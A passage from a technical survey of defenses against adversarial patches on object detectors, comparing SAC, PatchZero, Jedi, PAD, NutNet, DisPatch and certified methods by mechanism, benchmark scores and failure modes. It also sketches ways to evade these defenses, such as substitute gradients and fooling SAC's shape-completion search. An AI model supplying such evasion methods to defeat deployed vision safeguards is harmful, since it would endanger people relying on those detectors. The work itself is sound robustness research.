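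SAC scored about the same under two other attack methods. With a 100 × 100 patch on COCO, the undefended detector scored 14.2 and SAC scored 43.5 under MIM, a variant of PGD with momentum. Under DPatch, the scores were 29.1 and 44.1. Neither is a demanding test of generalization, because MIM is similar to the attack used in training and DPatch was much weaker than PGD.

The test on a different object detector is more convincing. Liu and colleagues put the same segmenter, without retraining, in front of SSD, a one-stage detector. SAC lowered mAP on clean images only from 44.5 to 44.4. Under a 100 × 100 PGD patch, it raised mAP from 11.4 to 38.8. This recovery is similar to the one with Faster R-CNN and supports the claim that operators can move a trained segmenter between detectors.

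All of these patches came from attacks that put no constraint on the patch's appearance, which produce patches that look like noise. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) reports that patches made with an image generator to resemble ordinary pictures, such as cats and dogs, defeated SAC. It suggests that this happened because SAC had trained on noisy patches. Liu and colleagues did not test adversarial textures either, and *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* describes this as a general gap in tests of defenses against physical attacks.

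### PatchZero's two training stages

PatchZero follows the same plan with a larger localizer and no shape completion. Xu and colleagues used PSPNet, a segmentation network that pools information over regions of several sizes, which helps it find both small and large patches. They started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, then trained the network on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, with patches of random size at random locations. PatchZero marks pixels at the same 0.5 threshold as SAC, widens the mask slightly, and fills the masked region with the dataset's average pixel value. Most networks subtract that average from their input, so the filled region reaches the detector as zeros, which gives the method its name.

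Xu and colleagues trained the localizer in two stages. They first used patches made by attacking only the detector. Once the localizer found these reliably, they switched to an adaptive attack on the localizer and detector together, generating new patches against the current weights at every training step.

Starting with the adaptive attack would seem more direct, but it gives bad training examples. To see why, take the fill formula from earlier, with *x* as the patched image and *x̂* as the filled one, and compute how the loss responds to pixel *j*:

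$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_j}=(1-M_j)\,q_j+\sum_i q_i\,(c_i-x_i)\,\frac{\partial M_i}{\partial x_j},\qquad q_i=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\hat{x}_i}$$

The term before the sum is the ordinary attack on the detector, through pixels that the mask leaves uncovered. The sum is the attack on the localizer. It measures how changing pixel *j* would alter the mask and therefore the loss, using the sigmoid substitute for the mask's derivative. Early in training, the localizer's response to a pixel is close to random, so the sum pushes the patch in random directions and the attack on both networks is poor. After stage one, the localizer's gradients carry information about what it responds to, which the attacker can use.

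Xu and colleagues say the two stages greatly speed up training and make the localizer more robust. Their main results don't include a localizer trained only on adaptive attacks, so it is unclear how much the two stages help.

Unlike self adversarial training, stage two keeps the object detector in the loop and needs the detector's labels. Its training patches therefore evade the localizer and harm the detector at once, as a real attacker's would. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Task-agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, an earlier version of the PatchZero paper, report that the patches start out like those of the detector-only attack and gradually become more granular. They had not expected the contest to settle, but after some time the attacker stopped finding more destructive patches. This is reassuring only about that particular attacker, and the adaptive test of PatchZero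 used the same kind of attack, with the same sigmoid, that the localizer had trained against.

### What a perfect mask would achieve

Xu and colleagues tested PatchZero on Pascal VOC with Faster R-CNN, pasting a 120 × 120 patch, about 8% of the image, at a random location. Their results include the ceiling set by a perfect mask. AP in this table is the stricter version, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

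| Condition | AP | AP50 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, undefended | 49.2 | 76.4 |
| Clean, PatchZero | 48.4 | 75.3 |
| Attacked, undefended | 6.5 | 10.9 |
| Attacked, perfect mask | 43.0 | 68.8 |
| Detector-only attack, PatchZero | 41.5 | 66.1 |
| Adaptive attack, PatchZero | 35.1 | 60.0 |

The ceiling of 43.0 is 6.2 points below the clean score. That loss comes from occlusion alone.

The undefended detector scores 36.5 points below the ceiling. PatchZero recovers 35.0 of those points (96%) under the detector-only attack and 28.6 (78%) under the adaptive attack, which also targets the localizer. Localization is therefore nearly perfect under the detector-only attack, and most of the remaining loss comes from occlusion. Under the adaptive attack, localization errors account for 7.9 points of loss, more than occlusion does.

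The best accuracy that masking can achieve depends on where the patch is. Much of a randomly placed patch covers background, but a patch worn on the chest always covers part of a person, and even a perfect mask could hurt detection of that person much more. Liu and colleagues also placed patches at random and didn't report results with a perfect mask, so their results don't show whether the four or five points SAC fails to recover on COCO are lost to occlusion or to bad masks.

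PatchZero loses 0.8 points of AP on clean images, so its localizer must sometimes mark regions that contain no patch. This seems to be rare, since Xu and colleagues measured a false positive rate of about five in a million on RESISC-45, a classification dataset of aerial and satellite images.

Results on the same dataset show that a localizer can find nearly all of a patch's pixels and still leave the model behind it vulnerable. The localizer found 99.8% of patch pixels under the detector-only attack and 98.8% under the adaptive attack, yet the image classifier's accuracy was six to nine points lower under the adaptive attack, depending on the attack algorithm. Xu and colleagues suspect that uncovered pixels at the patch's border caused the drop. Because 98.8% is an average, the localizer could also have missed most of the patch in a few images.

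### How SAC and PatchZero fail

Xu and colleagues show three common ways PatchZero fails. It may miss the patch, leaving the detector as vulnerable as before. It may find the patch but leave some adversarial pixels uncovered, usually at the edge. Widening the mask reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. PatchZero may also correctly mask a patch that lies on top of the main object, leaving too little of the object for the detector to recognize.

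Liu and colleagues found that SAC very rarely missed a patch completely. They also found that the detector missed objects covered by the mask. Because SAC fills the masked area with black, the detector sometimes reports the black square as a television, a traffic light or a suitcase on COCO. Liu and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the detector on images with black squares pasted in at random. That would probably work, but the operator would have to retrain the detector, which a front-end is meant to avoid.

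Liu and colleagues suggest reconstructing objects hidden behind the patch instead of blanking the area. This could help with faint patches, where some of the original image remains. It can't recover what is behind a printed patch, because the patch is opaque and none of the image behind it remains.

### Why the two sets of scores cannot be ranked

Under adaptive attack, SAC scored 44.0 and PatchZero 35.1. These numbers say almost nothing about which is better, because the two tests share little beyond the type of detector:

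| | SAC | PatchZero |
|---|---|---|
| Images | COCO, xView | Pascal VOC |
| Score | mAP at IoU 0.5 | AP averaged over IoU 0.5 to 0.95 |
| Patch size | 50 × 50 to 125 × 125 | 120 × 120 |
| Pixel limit ε | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Attack steps | 200 of size 0.01 | 100 of size 0.1 |
| Gradient at the threshold | Straight-through | Sigmoid |

PatchZero scores 35.1 by AP but 60.0 by AP50, which would reverse its ranking against SAC. Dividing by the clean score doesn't make the two comparable either, because the result still varies with the metric and test setup. PatchZero keeps 71% of its detector's clean performance by AP and 79% by AP50, while SAC keeps 90% on COCO with a 100 × 100 patch and 81% on xView.

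The pixel limit is harder to correct for because it has opposing effects. With ε at 0.3, an attacker can shift each pixel by at most 30% of its range, so the patch is a tinted version of the original image. Liu and colleagues found with SAC that fainter patches are harder to segment, so the limit makes the test harder for PatchZero. But it also gives the attacker less freedom to fool two networks at once.

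Xu and colleagues' results on ImageNet classification suggest that the second effect can be the larger one. They ran PGD with ε at 1.0, the full pixel range, and AutoPGD, which tunes its own step size, with ε at 0.3. AutoPGD did more damage to the undefended classifier, cutting accuracy to 9.4%, compared with 14.4% for PGD. But adaptive PGD did more damage to PatchZero, cutting accuracy to 55.5%, compared with 70.0% for adaptive AutoPGD. The ceiling with a perfect mask was about 81% in both cases. The two attacks differ in more than ε, so this isn't a clean comparison. Still, it gives a reason to think that PatchZero's 35.1 on Pascal VOC would have been lower against an opaque patch, the kind someone would print.

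Xu and colleagues did not test SAC because the two groups worked at almost the same time and SAC's code was not yet public. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) later compared the two segmenters more fairly by retraining both on the same attacked vehicles in CARLA, a driving simulator. In the examples shown, both removed noisy patches perfectly and missed a camouflage-like mosaic. SAC's shape completion also covered so much of the scene that it interfered with detection.

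## Designers' tests of localizers based on image statistics and generative models

The segmenters in SAC and PatchZero work best on patches like those in their training images. Other groups have looked for a feature that all patches share, so that a localizer does not need a collection of known patches. They have tried steep edges, disordered pixel values, a mismatch with the surroundings, and content that a model of ordinary images reproduces badly. Each of these features is an imperfect sign of a patch because ordinary scenes also contain it to some extent.

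### Steep edges: LGS

*Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) builds on the observation that patches at the time were dense with fine, high-contrast detail. Its method, LGS, computes how steeply the image changes at each pixel, scaled so that the steepest change in the image is 1. It divides this map into overlapping blocks of 15 × 15 pixels and flags every block whose average exceeds 0.1. It then multiplies each pixel in a flagged block by 1 − λ*g*, where *g* is the pixel's scaled steepness and λ is a constant, set to 2.3 in the main tests. At that setting, any pixel with *g* above 0.43 turns black, and flatter pixels only darken.

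Naseer and colleagues tested LGS only on an image classifier. A noise patch covering 2% of the image cut accuracy from 75.6% to 11.0%, and LGS restored it to 70.9%. LGS lowered accuracy on clean images by about 4.5 points. They then attacked the classifier with BPDA, treating LGS as the identity function when computing gradients. The attack succeeded on 18% of images with LGS and 88% without a defense. But an attacker could differentiate most of LGS directly because it is plain arithmetic, and that attack would probably have succeeded more often.

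The detector results for LGS come from designers of later defenses, who used it for comparison. In *PAD*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) attacked Faster R-CNN with a noisy 100 × 100 patch in the corner of Inria images. AP50 was 3.8 without a defense and 96.1 with LGS. But in the supplement, LGS raised AP50 only from 3.7 to 5.3 on YOLOv2 against a patch from Thys and colleagues. The smoothness penalty in the Thys attack removes some of the steep edges that trigger LGS, but that can't be the whole explanation, because LGS recovered 25 points against the same patch on Faster R-CNN.

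### Disordered pixel values: Jedi

Jedi, a defense by Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, uses entropy instead. If *p<sub>v</sub>* is the share of pixels in a block that have value *v*, the block's entropy in bits is

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log_2 p_v$$

Here are four small blocks of 16 pixels each:

| 4 × 4 block | Pixel values | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Bare wall | One value, 16 times | 0 bits |
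| Black-and-white checkerboard | Two values, 8 times each | 1 bit |
| Gravel | Four values twice each, eight values once each | 3.5 bits |
| Noisy patch | 16 values, once each | 4 bits |

A threshold of 2 bits separates the patch from the wall but also flags the gravel. Raising it to 3.75 bits avoids flagging the gravel but also misses a patch with a few repeated colors. The checkerboard has the steepest edges possible, so LGS would darken it, but an entropy threshold would not flag it. *H* does not depend on the order of the pixels, so a smooth ramp through 16 shades of gray scores 4 bits, the same as noise.

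Tarchoun and colleagues compared 50 × 50 crops of patches and natural photographs and found that the patches' mean entropy was at least 30% higher, though the two ranges overlapped somewhat. They attribute the difference to the optimization, which packs a lot of information into a small area. When they tracked a patch during optimization, its entropy started near zero and rose almost to that of random noise.

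Jedi slides a window over the image, computes the entropy at each position, and keeps the positions above a threshold. A fixed threshold didn't suit every scene, so Jedi uses the average entropy of clean images plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and adjusts the multiple for each image. It then discards scattered spots, which mostly come from natural edges. A small autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it) turns the remaining fragments into a complete patch outline. Tarchoun and colleagues trained it on masks of likely patch shapes, sizes and positions. Jedi therefore needs clean images from its intended setting and some idea of patch shapes, but no examples of patch content. Finally, it inpaints the patch area from the edge inward, giving each pixel a weighted average of its neighbors outside the area still to be filled.

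Jedi's effectiveness depended heavily on the scene. On CASIA, a set of indoor images taken under controlled conditions, the patch cut AP from 91.5 to 39.6 and Jedi raised it to 88.2, recovering 94% of the loss. On Inria's outdoor photographs, the patch cut AP from 53.2 to 12.2 and Jedi raised it to 28.0, recovering 39%. Tarchoun and colleagues describe Inria as a high-entropy environment, so the weaker recovery there fits the gravel example, although the two tests also differ in other ways.

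Jedi's designers also report that it detects 90% of patches on average, counting a patch as detected if the mask overlaps the true region with an IoU above 0.5. That figure matches the average over three of their four benchmarks. On the fourth, which used naturalistic patches on Inria, Jedi detected 38.8% of patches and LGS detected 73.1%.

### A mismatch with the surroundings: PAD

A shelf full of goods has high entropy nearly everywhere, so the entropy map doesn't help locate a patch in front of it. PAD compares a region with the rest of the image in two ways. Jing and colleagues reason that a patch is unrelated to the scene around it and that it usually comes from a different source, with a different image quality.

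For the first comparison, PAD computes the mutual information between each window and its four neighbors. Mutual information measures how much knowing one region reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(A;B)=H(A)-H(A\mid B)$$

By this reasoning, a patch should share little information with its neighbors and score low. But the formulas in *PAD* pick out regions with high scores. They average the mutual information, add it to the other map, and set everything below a threshold to zero. *PAD* doesn't explain the mismatch.

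One possible reason the method works anyway is that small windows give misleading estimates of mutual information. If two adjacent 4 × 4 blocks are noisy and each has 16 different values, every pair of corresponding pixels is also unique, so each block and the set of pairs all have an entropy of 4 bits. The estimate is then 4 + 4 − 4 = 4 bits, the maximum, even if the blocks are unrelated, while two flat blocks score zero. With 256 brightness levels there are 65,536 possible pairs, so even a window of a few thousand pixels is too small to avoid this. PAD's first map may therefore be partly another measure of entropy, though in the examples in the supplement to *PAD* it stayed much steadier than Jedi's map on crowded shelves.

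The second comparison comes from methods for detecting doctored photographs. When software recompresses a JPEG image, each region changes by an amount that depends on how strongly it was compressed before. PAD recompresses the image at several quality settings and maps how much each region changes.

PAD gives the two maps equal weight and keeps the highest fifth of the combined values. It does this even for clean images, so a later step has to remove small specks and thin bridges. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose segmentation network, then outlines every region in the image. PAD blackens each region if the remaining map covers more than half of it. None of these steps requires training on patches.

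On Faster R-CNN, AP50 averaged over six naturalistic patches was 65.2 without a defense, 66.4 with SAC, 67.5 with Jedi, 70.4 with LGS and 83.5 with PAD. Clean AP50 stayed at 96.1. PAD was less effective in harder scenes. Against the T-SEA attack, it raised AP50 from 17.1 to 74.9 on Inria, but only from 10.6 to 30.9 on people in COCO.

Some of PAD's advantage may come from the way the tests added the patches. Pasting a patch digitally into a photograph creates the difference in compression that PAD's recompression map detects. A camera compresses a printed patch together with the rest of the scene, and Jing and colleagues acknowledge that this cue weakens in physical attacks. In one digital test, the recompression map alone gave an AP50 of 86.3, against 78.6 for the mutual-information map alone. On photographs of printed patches, the mutual-information map did better.

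### Blocks that an autoencoder can't rebuild: NutNet

In *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder to reconstruct pieces of ordinary images. Their defense, NutNet, divides a 416 × 416 image into 1,024 blocks of 13 × 13 pixels and passes each one through this network. If the output is very different from the input, the block probably belongs to a patch. Because the blocks are small, a patch fills most of any block it falls in, and the network needs only about 5,000 parameters, compared with over a million for SAC's segmenter.

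Training on clean images alone doesn't work, because the network learns to copy its input, including any patches. Lin and colleagues therefore also pasted blocks of random noise into the training images and trained the network to output noise for those, which they call destructive training. The training uses no adversarial patches, and noise from a different distribution worked about as well.

NutNet marks a pixel only if the average error over its block exceeds one threshold and the error at the pixel itself exceeds another. It fills the marked pixels with gray. Against a patch made with the method of Thys and colleagues on YOLOv3, AP50 was 83.7 with both tests, 76.3 with the block test alone and 68.7 with the pixel test alone.

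Lin and colleagues also measured how close NutNet comes to the perfect-mask ceiling by covering the true patch area with a gray square. These are AP50 scores for YOLOv2 on Inria, where the clean score was 84.7:

| Patch height ÷ diagonal of the person's box | Undefended | NutNet | Gray square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32.7 | 76.2 | 79.8 |
| 0.3 | 6.6 | 65.6 | 67.2 |
| 0.4 | 2.3 | 34.4 | 33.4 |

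NutNet removes these patches almost perfectly, but a large patch still hides most people. At a ratio of 0.4, where the patch covers more than 40% of a box 100 pixels wide and 240 high, the ceiling is 33.4 and a better localizer couldn't help.

NutNet did less well on naturalistic patches. It raised YOLOv2's AP50 from 63.7 to 70.8 but lowered YOLOv4's from 87.7 to 85.1, because the patch had done little harm to YOLOv4. It did best on appearing attacks, where it cut the false object's AP50 from an average of 80.1 to 2.0. Most other defenses barely affected these attacks. Tightening NutNet's thresholds from the loosest to the strictest settings tested eliminated the false person created by the patch, which had scored an AP50 of 45.7, but lowered clean AP50 from 87.7 to 80.0.

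### Regenerating the image: DIFFender and DisPatch

A diffusion model learns to generate images by removing noise in small steps. A defender can add noise to a photograph and have the model remove it, which tends to replace unusual detail with ordinary detail. The problem is choosing how much noise to add. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) shows the results of applying four noise levels to a whole image. The patch remained at the two lower levels, and the overall structure of the scene was degraded at the two higher ones.

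DIFFender uses a single diffusion model, steered by tuned prompts, to locate the patch and then restore that region. *DIFFender* (2023) reports that the method outperformed LGS, SAC, Jedi and other defenses under adaptive attack on ImageNet classifiers. These results are only indirect evidence about object detectors, which output many boxes that a patch can suppress separately.

Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025), in *DISPATCH*, built a diffusion defense specifically for detectors. DisPatch lays a 32 × 32 checkerboard over the image and has an inpainting model fill the white squares, using the black ones as context. It then swaps the colors and repeats the process. The generated squares from the two passes together form a complete regenerated image.

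Regenerating the image also alters real objects, so DisPatch uses only parts of the regenerated image. It measures how much each pixel changed, smooths the result, and splits the pixels into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering method. It then replaces only the pixels in the group that changed more. This avoids having to set a threshold, but k-means also finds two groups in a clean image, so DisPatch normally replaces something in every image. Ma and colleagues accept these false alarms because the replacement looks like ordinary content instead of a blacked-out area.

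Performance depends on the grid size, because squares that are too large can completely cover a small object and squares that are too small leave the model with little context. With a 64 × 64 grid, AP50 for YOLOv3 under the patch attack fell from 90.3 to 74.7. The model also receives half of the patch as input in every pass, and patch-like patterns sometimes remain visible in the output, though Ma and colleagues found that these no longer fooled the detector.

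Ma and colleagues tested three detectors on the Inria dataset against three attacks: the standard patch, a naturalistic patch and an adversarial texture. Average AP50 under attack was 68.6 with no defense, 70.1 with SAC, 81.2 with NutNet, 83.4 with Jedi, 87.2 with PAD and 89.3 with DisPatch. PAD beat DisPatch by 68.1 to 66.7 on average recall, a stricter measure that also rewards well-fitted boxes. On clean images, DisPatch raised AP50 from 93.9 with no defense to 95.1. Ma and colleagues attribute this to having trained the diffusion model and the detectors on the same dataset, COCO, so regeneration makes images more like the detectors' training images.

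### Blanking, inpainting or regenerating

More elaborate fills don't always help. The supplement to *PAD* compares black fill with Jedi's inpainting method for nine patches on five detectors, and black fill scored higher in 38 of the 45 cases. This may be partly because inpainting from the edge inward can copy leftover patch colors into the hole if the mask is slightly too small.

Lin and colleagues filled the masked area with plausible content from a generative network, which raised NutNet's AP50 by about four points on average compared with gray fill but cut the speed by more than half. A detector may only need something that looks like a torso between a head and legs, so the best accuracy possible with a perfect mask is higher for a good generator than for a gray square.

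Blacking out a patch also creates problems with appearing attacks. Ma and colleagues show examples in which PAD correctly blacked out the patch but the detector reported the black area as an object, as Liu and colleagues had seen with SAC. On APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches designed to create false objects, the untargeted attack success rate was 42.4% without a defense, 33.8% with PAD and 24.8% with DisPatch. NutNet's gray fill did about as well as DisPatch's regeneration, at 25.0%.

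### What the methods gain over segmenters, and what they cost

These localizers improve on segmenters mainly for patches that the segmenters weren't trained on. Jing and colleagues counted how often each defense covered at least half of a patch. The segmenter SAC did so for every noisy corner patch, but less than 2% of the time for five of the six naturalistic patches. PAD's rate on the naturalistic patches ranged from 31% to 81%.

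False alarms often lower detection accuracy on clean images. Lin and colleagues found that on clean COCO photographs, Jedi cut YOLOv2's mAP from 38.0 to 21.1, while SAC caused no loss. On YOLOv3, mAP fell from 51.3 to 43.9 with Jedi, 46.2 with LGS and 49.4 with NutNet. Designers who test only on pedestrians can easily miss these losses, because on Inria the same defenses usually lower the score by a point or less. COCO has many small objects from 80 classes, so a misplaced mask can erase more of them.

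Other methods are slow. In tests by Ma and colleagues, PAD took more than a minute per image and DisPatch about a third of a second. *AntiStyler*, a newer defense that masks pixels with a "random" style, lists slow processing and lower accuracy on clean images as the two common limitations of earlier defenses. *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, by Wang, Ni and colleagues, also lists difficulty with patches that are tiny, irregular or similar to the background.

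Three of the groups tested overlapping sets of defenses on YOLOv3 and Inria with patches made by the method of Thys and colleagues. Their AP50 scores differ considerably:

| Defense | Jing and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 20.6 | 49.8 |
| LGS | 60.2 | 45.0 | not tested |
| SAC | 79.4 | 45.6 | 57.9 |
| Jedi | 74.2 | 63.0 | 75.0 |
| PAD | 85.8 | not tested | 81.1 |
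| NutNet | not tested | 83.7 | 80.8 |
| DisPatch | not tested | not tested | 90.3 |

In each column, the group's own defense ranks first. SAC gains 35 points in one test and 8 in another, and it beats Jedi only in the test by Jing and colleagues. The results evidently depend heavily on details such as the particular patch and its placement. Lin and colleagues also ran their test a second time, changing only whether they blurred, rotated and shifted the patch, and LGS's score went from 45.0 to 73.3. Zheng and colleagues later built their benchmark to compare the defenses under the same conditions.

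Most of these localizers also depend on a fixed threshold, which an attacker can target. Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) tried to avoid this in *SpaNN*, which takes the output of the model's first layer and marks the strongly active points at many thresholds in turn. It clusters the points at each threshold, and a small classifier uses the way the clusters change as the threshold rises to decide whether the image has been attacked. This works for any number of patches, and Byrd Victorica and colleagues report at least 86% accuracy in telling attacked images from clean ones in object detection. But SpaNN only detects the attack and produces no mask, so the object detector still misses the person.

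### The designers' adaptive attacks

Jing and colleagues ran no adaptive attack on PAD. They argue in the supplement that, to evade PAD, a patch would have to match the quality and content of its surroundings, which change with every scene, so one printed patch could not be reused. They add that a patch that blended in so well would hardly disturb the detector. But an attacker needs much less than a perfect match. PAD blackens a region only if SAM outlines it and the suspicious area covers more than half of it. If a patch blended into a shirt well enough for SAM to outline the two as one region, PAD might leave the patch in place.

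Tarchoun and colleagues attacked Jedi with patches whose entropy they had limited. Shannon entropy has no usable gradient, so they paused the optimization at intervals and merged similar colors until the entropy was low enough. The patches partly evaded Jedi, but their success rate without any defense fell from 64% to 8%. Tarchoun and colleagues suggest that effective patches may inherently need high entropy.

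That conclusion is premature for detectors, because the test used a classifier. In the same paper, naturalistic patches succeeded at most 8% of the time on classifiers but worked well enough on detectors for a full set of experiments. Classifiers may be harder to fool with orderly patches than detectors are. Merging colors is also a crude search. An attacker could instead replace the exact count of pixel values with a smooth approximation that has a gradient.

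For NutNet and DisPatch, the designers used nearly the same attack. They minimized

$$L_{attack}+\alpha D$$

where *L<sub>attack</sub>* is the usual hiding loss and *D* is the difference between the original and the reconstructed or regenerated image, which gives the patch away. (In the DisPatch test, *D* covers only the patch.) A larger α puts more weight on escaping the defense. These are the AP50 scores for YOLOv3:

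| Attack | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet, detector-only | 20.6 | 83.7 |
| NutNet, α below 1 | 42.9 | 76.9 |
| NutNet, α above 1 | 63.0 | 80.5 |
| DisPatch, detector-only | 49.8 | 90.3 |
| DisPatch, α = 0.5 | 76.1 | 90.8 |
| DisPatch, α = 1 | 80.2 | 90.8 |
| DisPatch, α = 5 | 85.7 | 90.4 |

The adaptive patches did no more damage to DisPatch than the ordinary one. The same was true of NutNet on YOLOv2 and YOLOv4, but on YOLOv3 knowing about the defense helped the attacker by up to 7 points. As in the test of Ad-YOLO, the attacks mostly failed to produce a more damaging patch than one the attacker already had.

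Lin and colleagues explain this by a conflict between the two goals. During optimization, the gradients of *L<sub>attack</sub>* and *D* pointed in opposing directions, and Ma and colleagues found the same with DisPatch. But the optimization tends to produce that pattern whether or not the defense is strong. Leaving aside the limits on pixel values, the gradient of the whole sum is zero at a minimum, so

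$$\nabla L_{attack}=-\alpha\nabla D$$

and the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. This happens with any two losses that don't reach their minimum at the same patch. It means that improving one costs something in the other, but a patch could still be good enough at both.

The penalty is also stricter than the attack requires. A patch can evade NutNet's block test by keeping its reconstruction error below the threshold, but the penalty keeps pushing the error toward zero, which weakens the attack on the detector. For DisPatch, even the smallest α tested raised the undefended score from 49.8 to 76.1, so the patch had already lost most of its effect. Ma and colleagues report no α values between 0 and 0.5, where a better compromise might lie.

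Both attacks compute *L<sub>attack</sub>* on the image before the defense changes it, so the optimization doesn't account for how the detector responds to the altered image. Lin and colleagues write that an attacker can't optimize through NutNet's mask because it isn't differentiable. Liu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues had already used substitute gradients to get around this problem when attacking their own defenses.

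## What can be proved about removing or detecting a patch

A front-end that survives its designers' adaptive attack may still fail against a better one. A proof would rule out failure for every attack within stated limits, such as all attacks that change pixels only inside one square of known size. For SAC, Liu and colleagues proved only that shape completion covers the whole patch if the segmenter's mask is accurate enough. DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker are certified defenses with proofs about the detections themselves, but neither uses a learned patch localizer.

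### SAC's shape completion

Suppose the true patch is an *s* × *s* square with mask *M*, and the segmenter returns a mask *M̂*. Their Hamming distance *d*(*M̂*, *M*) is the number of pixels on which they disagree, meaning the patch pixels that the segmenter missed plus the other pixels that it marked by mistake. Shape completion goes through every position where an *s* × *s* square fits in the image. It keeps each square whose mask is within γ*s*² pixels of *M̂*, where γ is a chosen tolerance between 0 and 1, and the final mask is the union of all the squares it kept. The theorem is

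$$d(\hat M,M)\le\gamma s^2\ \Longrightarrow\ \text{the final mask covers the whole patch}$$

The union contains the true patch, because the patch is one of the squares that the algorithm checks and, by assumption, is close enough to keep. Any smaller mask could miss the patch, since each square that the algorithm kept might be the true one.

For example, a 100 × 100 patch has 10,000 pixels. With γ = 0.3, if the segmenter finds 7,500 of the patch's pixels and wrongly marks 400 pixels outside it, the distance is 2,500 + 400 = 2,900 pixels, or 0.29 of the patch's area, so the theorem guarantees full coverage. If it finds only 6,900 and makes the same 400 mistakes, the distance is 3,500 pixels, or 0.35, and there is no guarantee. The final mask might then cover the patch, miss part of it, or be empty.

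Comparing every square with the mask pixel by pixel would be slow. A 500 × 500 image has about 160,000 positions for a 100 × 100 square, so this would take some 40 billion comparisons. Liu and colleagues avoid this with cumulative sums. They first build a table *C* in which *C*(*i*, *j*) is the number of marked pixels in the rectangle between the image's top-left corner and pixel (*i*, *j*). Four entries then give the number of marked pixels *N* inside any square with its top-left corner at (*i*, *j*):

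$$N=C(i{+}s{-}1,\,j{+}s{-}1)-C(i{-}1,\,j{+}s{-}1)-C(i{+}s{-}1,\,j{-}1)+C(i{-}1,\,j{-}1)$$

If *F* is the number of marked pixels in the whole image, the segmenter missed *s*² − *N* pixels of that square and marked *F* − *N* outside it, so the distance is *s*² + *F* − 2*N*. In the first example this is 10,000 + 7,900 − 15,000 = 2,900, as before. The algorithm uses a second table of the same kind, built from the positions of the squares it kept, to find which pixels lie in at least one of them. The total work is proportional to the number of pixels.

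### The price of the guarantee and its limits

The final mask is usually larger than the patch. Suppose the patch is 100 by 100 pixels, the segmenter's mask is perfect and γ is 0.3. A square shifted sideways by *k* pixels misses *k* columns of the patch and adds *k* columns outside it, so it differs from the mask by 200*k* pixels. The algorithm keeps the square if this difference is at most 3,000 pixels, which allows shifts of up to 15 pixels. The same holds in all four directions, so the final mask extends up to 15 pixels beyond the patch on each side. It blacks out about 16,400 pixels to remove a patch of 10,000, and the extra pixels may belong to the object the detector has to find.

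A smaller γ reduces this waste but makes the guarantee less likely to hold, so SAC searches for a value. It starts at γ = 0.10, then tries 0.37, 0.56 and so on for up to 15 steps, and stops as soon as the mask is not empty. With a perfect mask it stops at 0.10, and the margin shrinks to 5 pixels. SAC isn't given the patch's size, so at each step it tries every size on a preset list and combines the results. The list for COCO is 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 pixels.

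The search weakens the guarantee, which holds only if the true patch is within the γ at which the search stops. In the second example, where the distance was 0.35, the search would cover the patch if it reached 0.37. But a smaller square can end the search too early. Suppose an attacker gets the segmenter to mark only a 25 × 25 block of a 100 × 100 patch. The block matches a size on the list exactly, so the search stops at 0.10 and masks little more than the block. The true patch differs from the block by 9,375 pixels, a distance of 0.94, and over 90% of it reaches the detector. Liu and colleagues don't report an attack that does this, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

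The theorem also assumes the patch's shape is known. The candidates are all upright squares, so the theorem doesn't cover a printed square seen at an angle, or the circles, triangles and other shapes in SAC's tests.

The biggest gap is that nothing limits how much an attacker can make the segmenter's mask differ from the true mask. No segmenter could keep that difference within a useful γ for every possible patch, including harmless ones that leave the image unchanged. A full proof would therefore have to show that any patch the segmenter misses is too weak to fool the detector, which SAC does not do.

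### DetectorGuard: an alert when an object goes unexplained

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) adds a second network whose design limits the attacker's influence. An ordinary detector produces boxes, while the second network, an "objectness predictor", marks regions that seem to contain an object, without naming it. If it marks a sizable region that no box overlaps, the system raises an alert, on the assumption that a patch has hidden something there.

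A patch has limited influence on the predictor because each feature depends on only a 33 × 33 pixel window, and neighboring windows start 8 pixels apart. A 32 × 32 pixel patch can therefore affect at most (32 + 33 − 1)/8 = 8 features in each direction, or 64 of the 2,304 features computed from a 416 × 416 image. Each feature contributes a score for each class, and the predictor replaces negative scores with zero before adding them up. Since raising scores would only make an alert more likely, the most an attacker can do to hide an object is reduce the affected scores to zero.

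This makes the worst case easy to compute. For each object in a test image, Xiang and Mittal first check that the ordinary detector finds it without a patch. Then, for each possible patch location, they set the affected scores to zero and check whether the predictor would still mark a large enough cluster inside the object's box. If it would for every location, the object is certified, which means the system will either detect part of the object or raise an alert, whatever the patch looks like. The proof doesn't cover the class label, so the system might report a pedestrian as a car.

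DetectorGuard loses little accuracy on clean images because it ignores cases where the detector reports an object that the predictor missed. With YOLOv4 on Pascal VOC, AP fell from 92.9 to 92.4, although 4.0% of clean images triggered a false alert. It roughly doubles the running time on one GPU. An alert doesn't restore the missing detection, so it is much less useful when nobody can take over, as the driver of a self-driving car could.

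### ObjectSeeker: masking without finding the patch

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) returns to removing the patch, but without trying to locate it. It draws 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal ones across the image. Blanking the image on each side of each line in turn gives 120 masked images. An ordinary detector then runs on these and on the original.

For example, take a 620 × 620 image, where the lines are 20 pixels apart, and a 62 × 62 patch, which covers 1% of the image. Suppose the patch spans columns 203 to 265 and lies on a bus that spans columns 150 to 400. Blanking everything left of the line at 280 removes the patch and leaves 120 columns of the bus visible. Blanking everything right of the line at 200 also removes the patch and leaves 50 columns visible. Blanking one side of some of the horizontal lines removes it too. The attacker can't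 influence the detector's output on any of these masked images because they contain no adversarial pixels. The defense doesn't need to identify which images these are.
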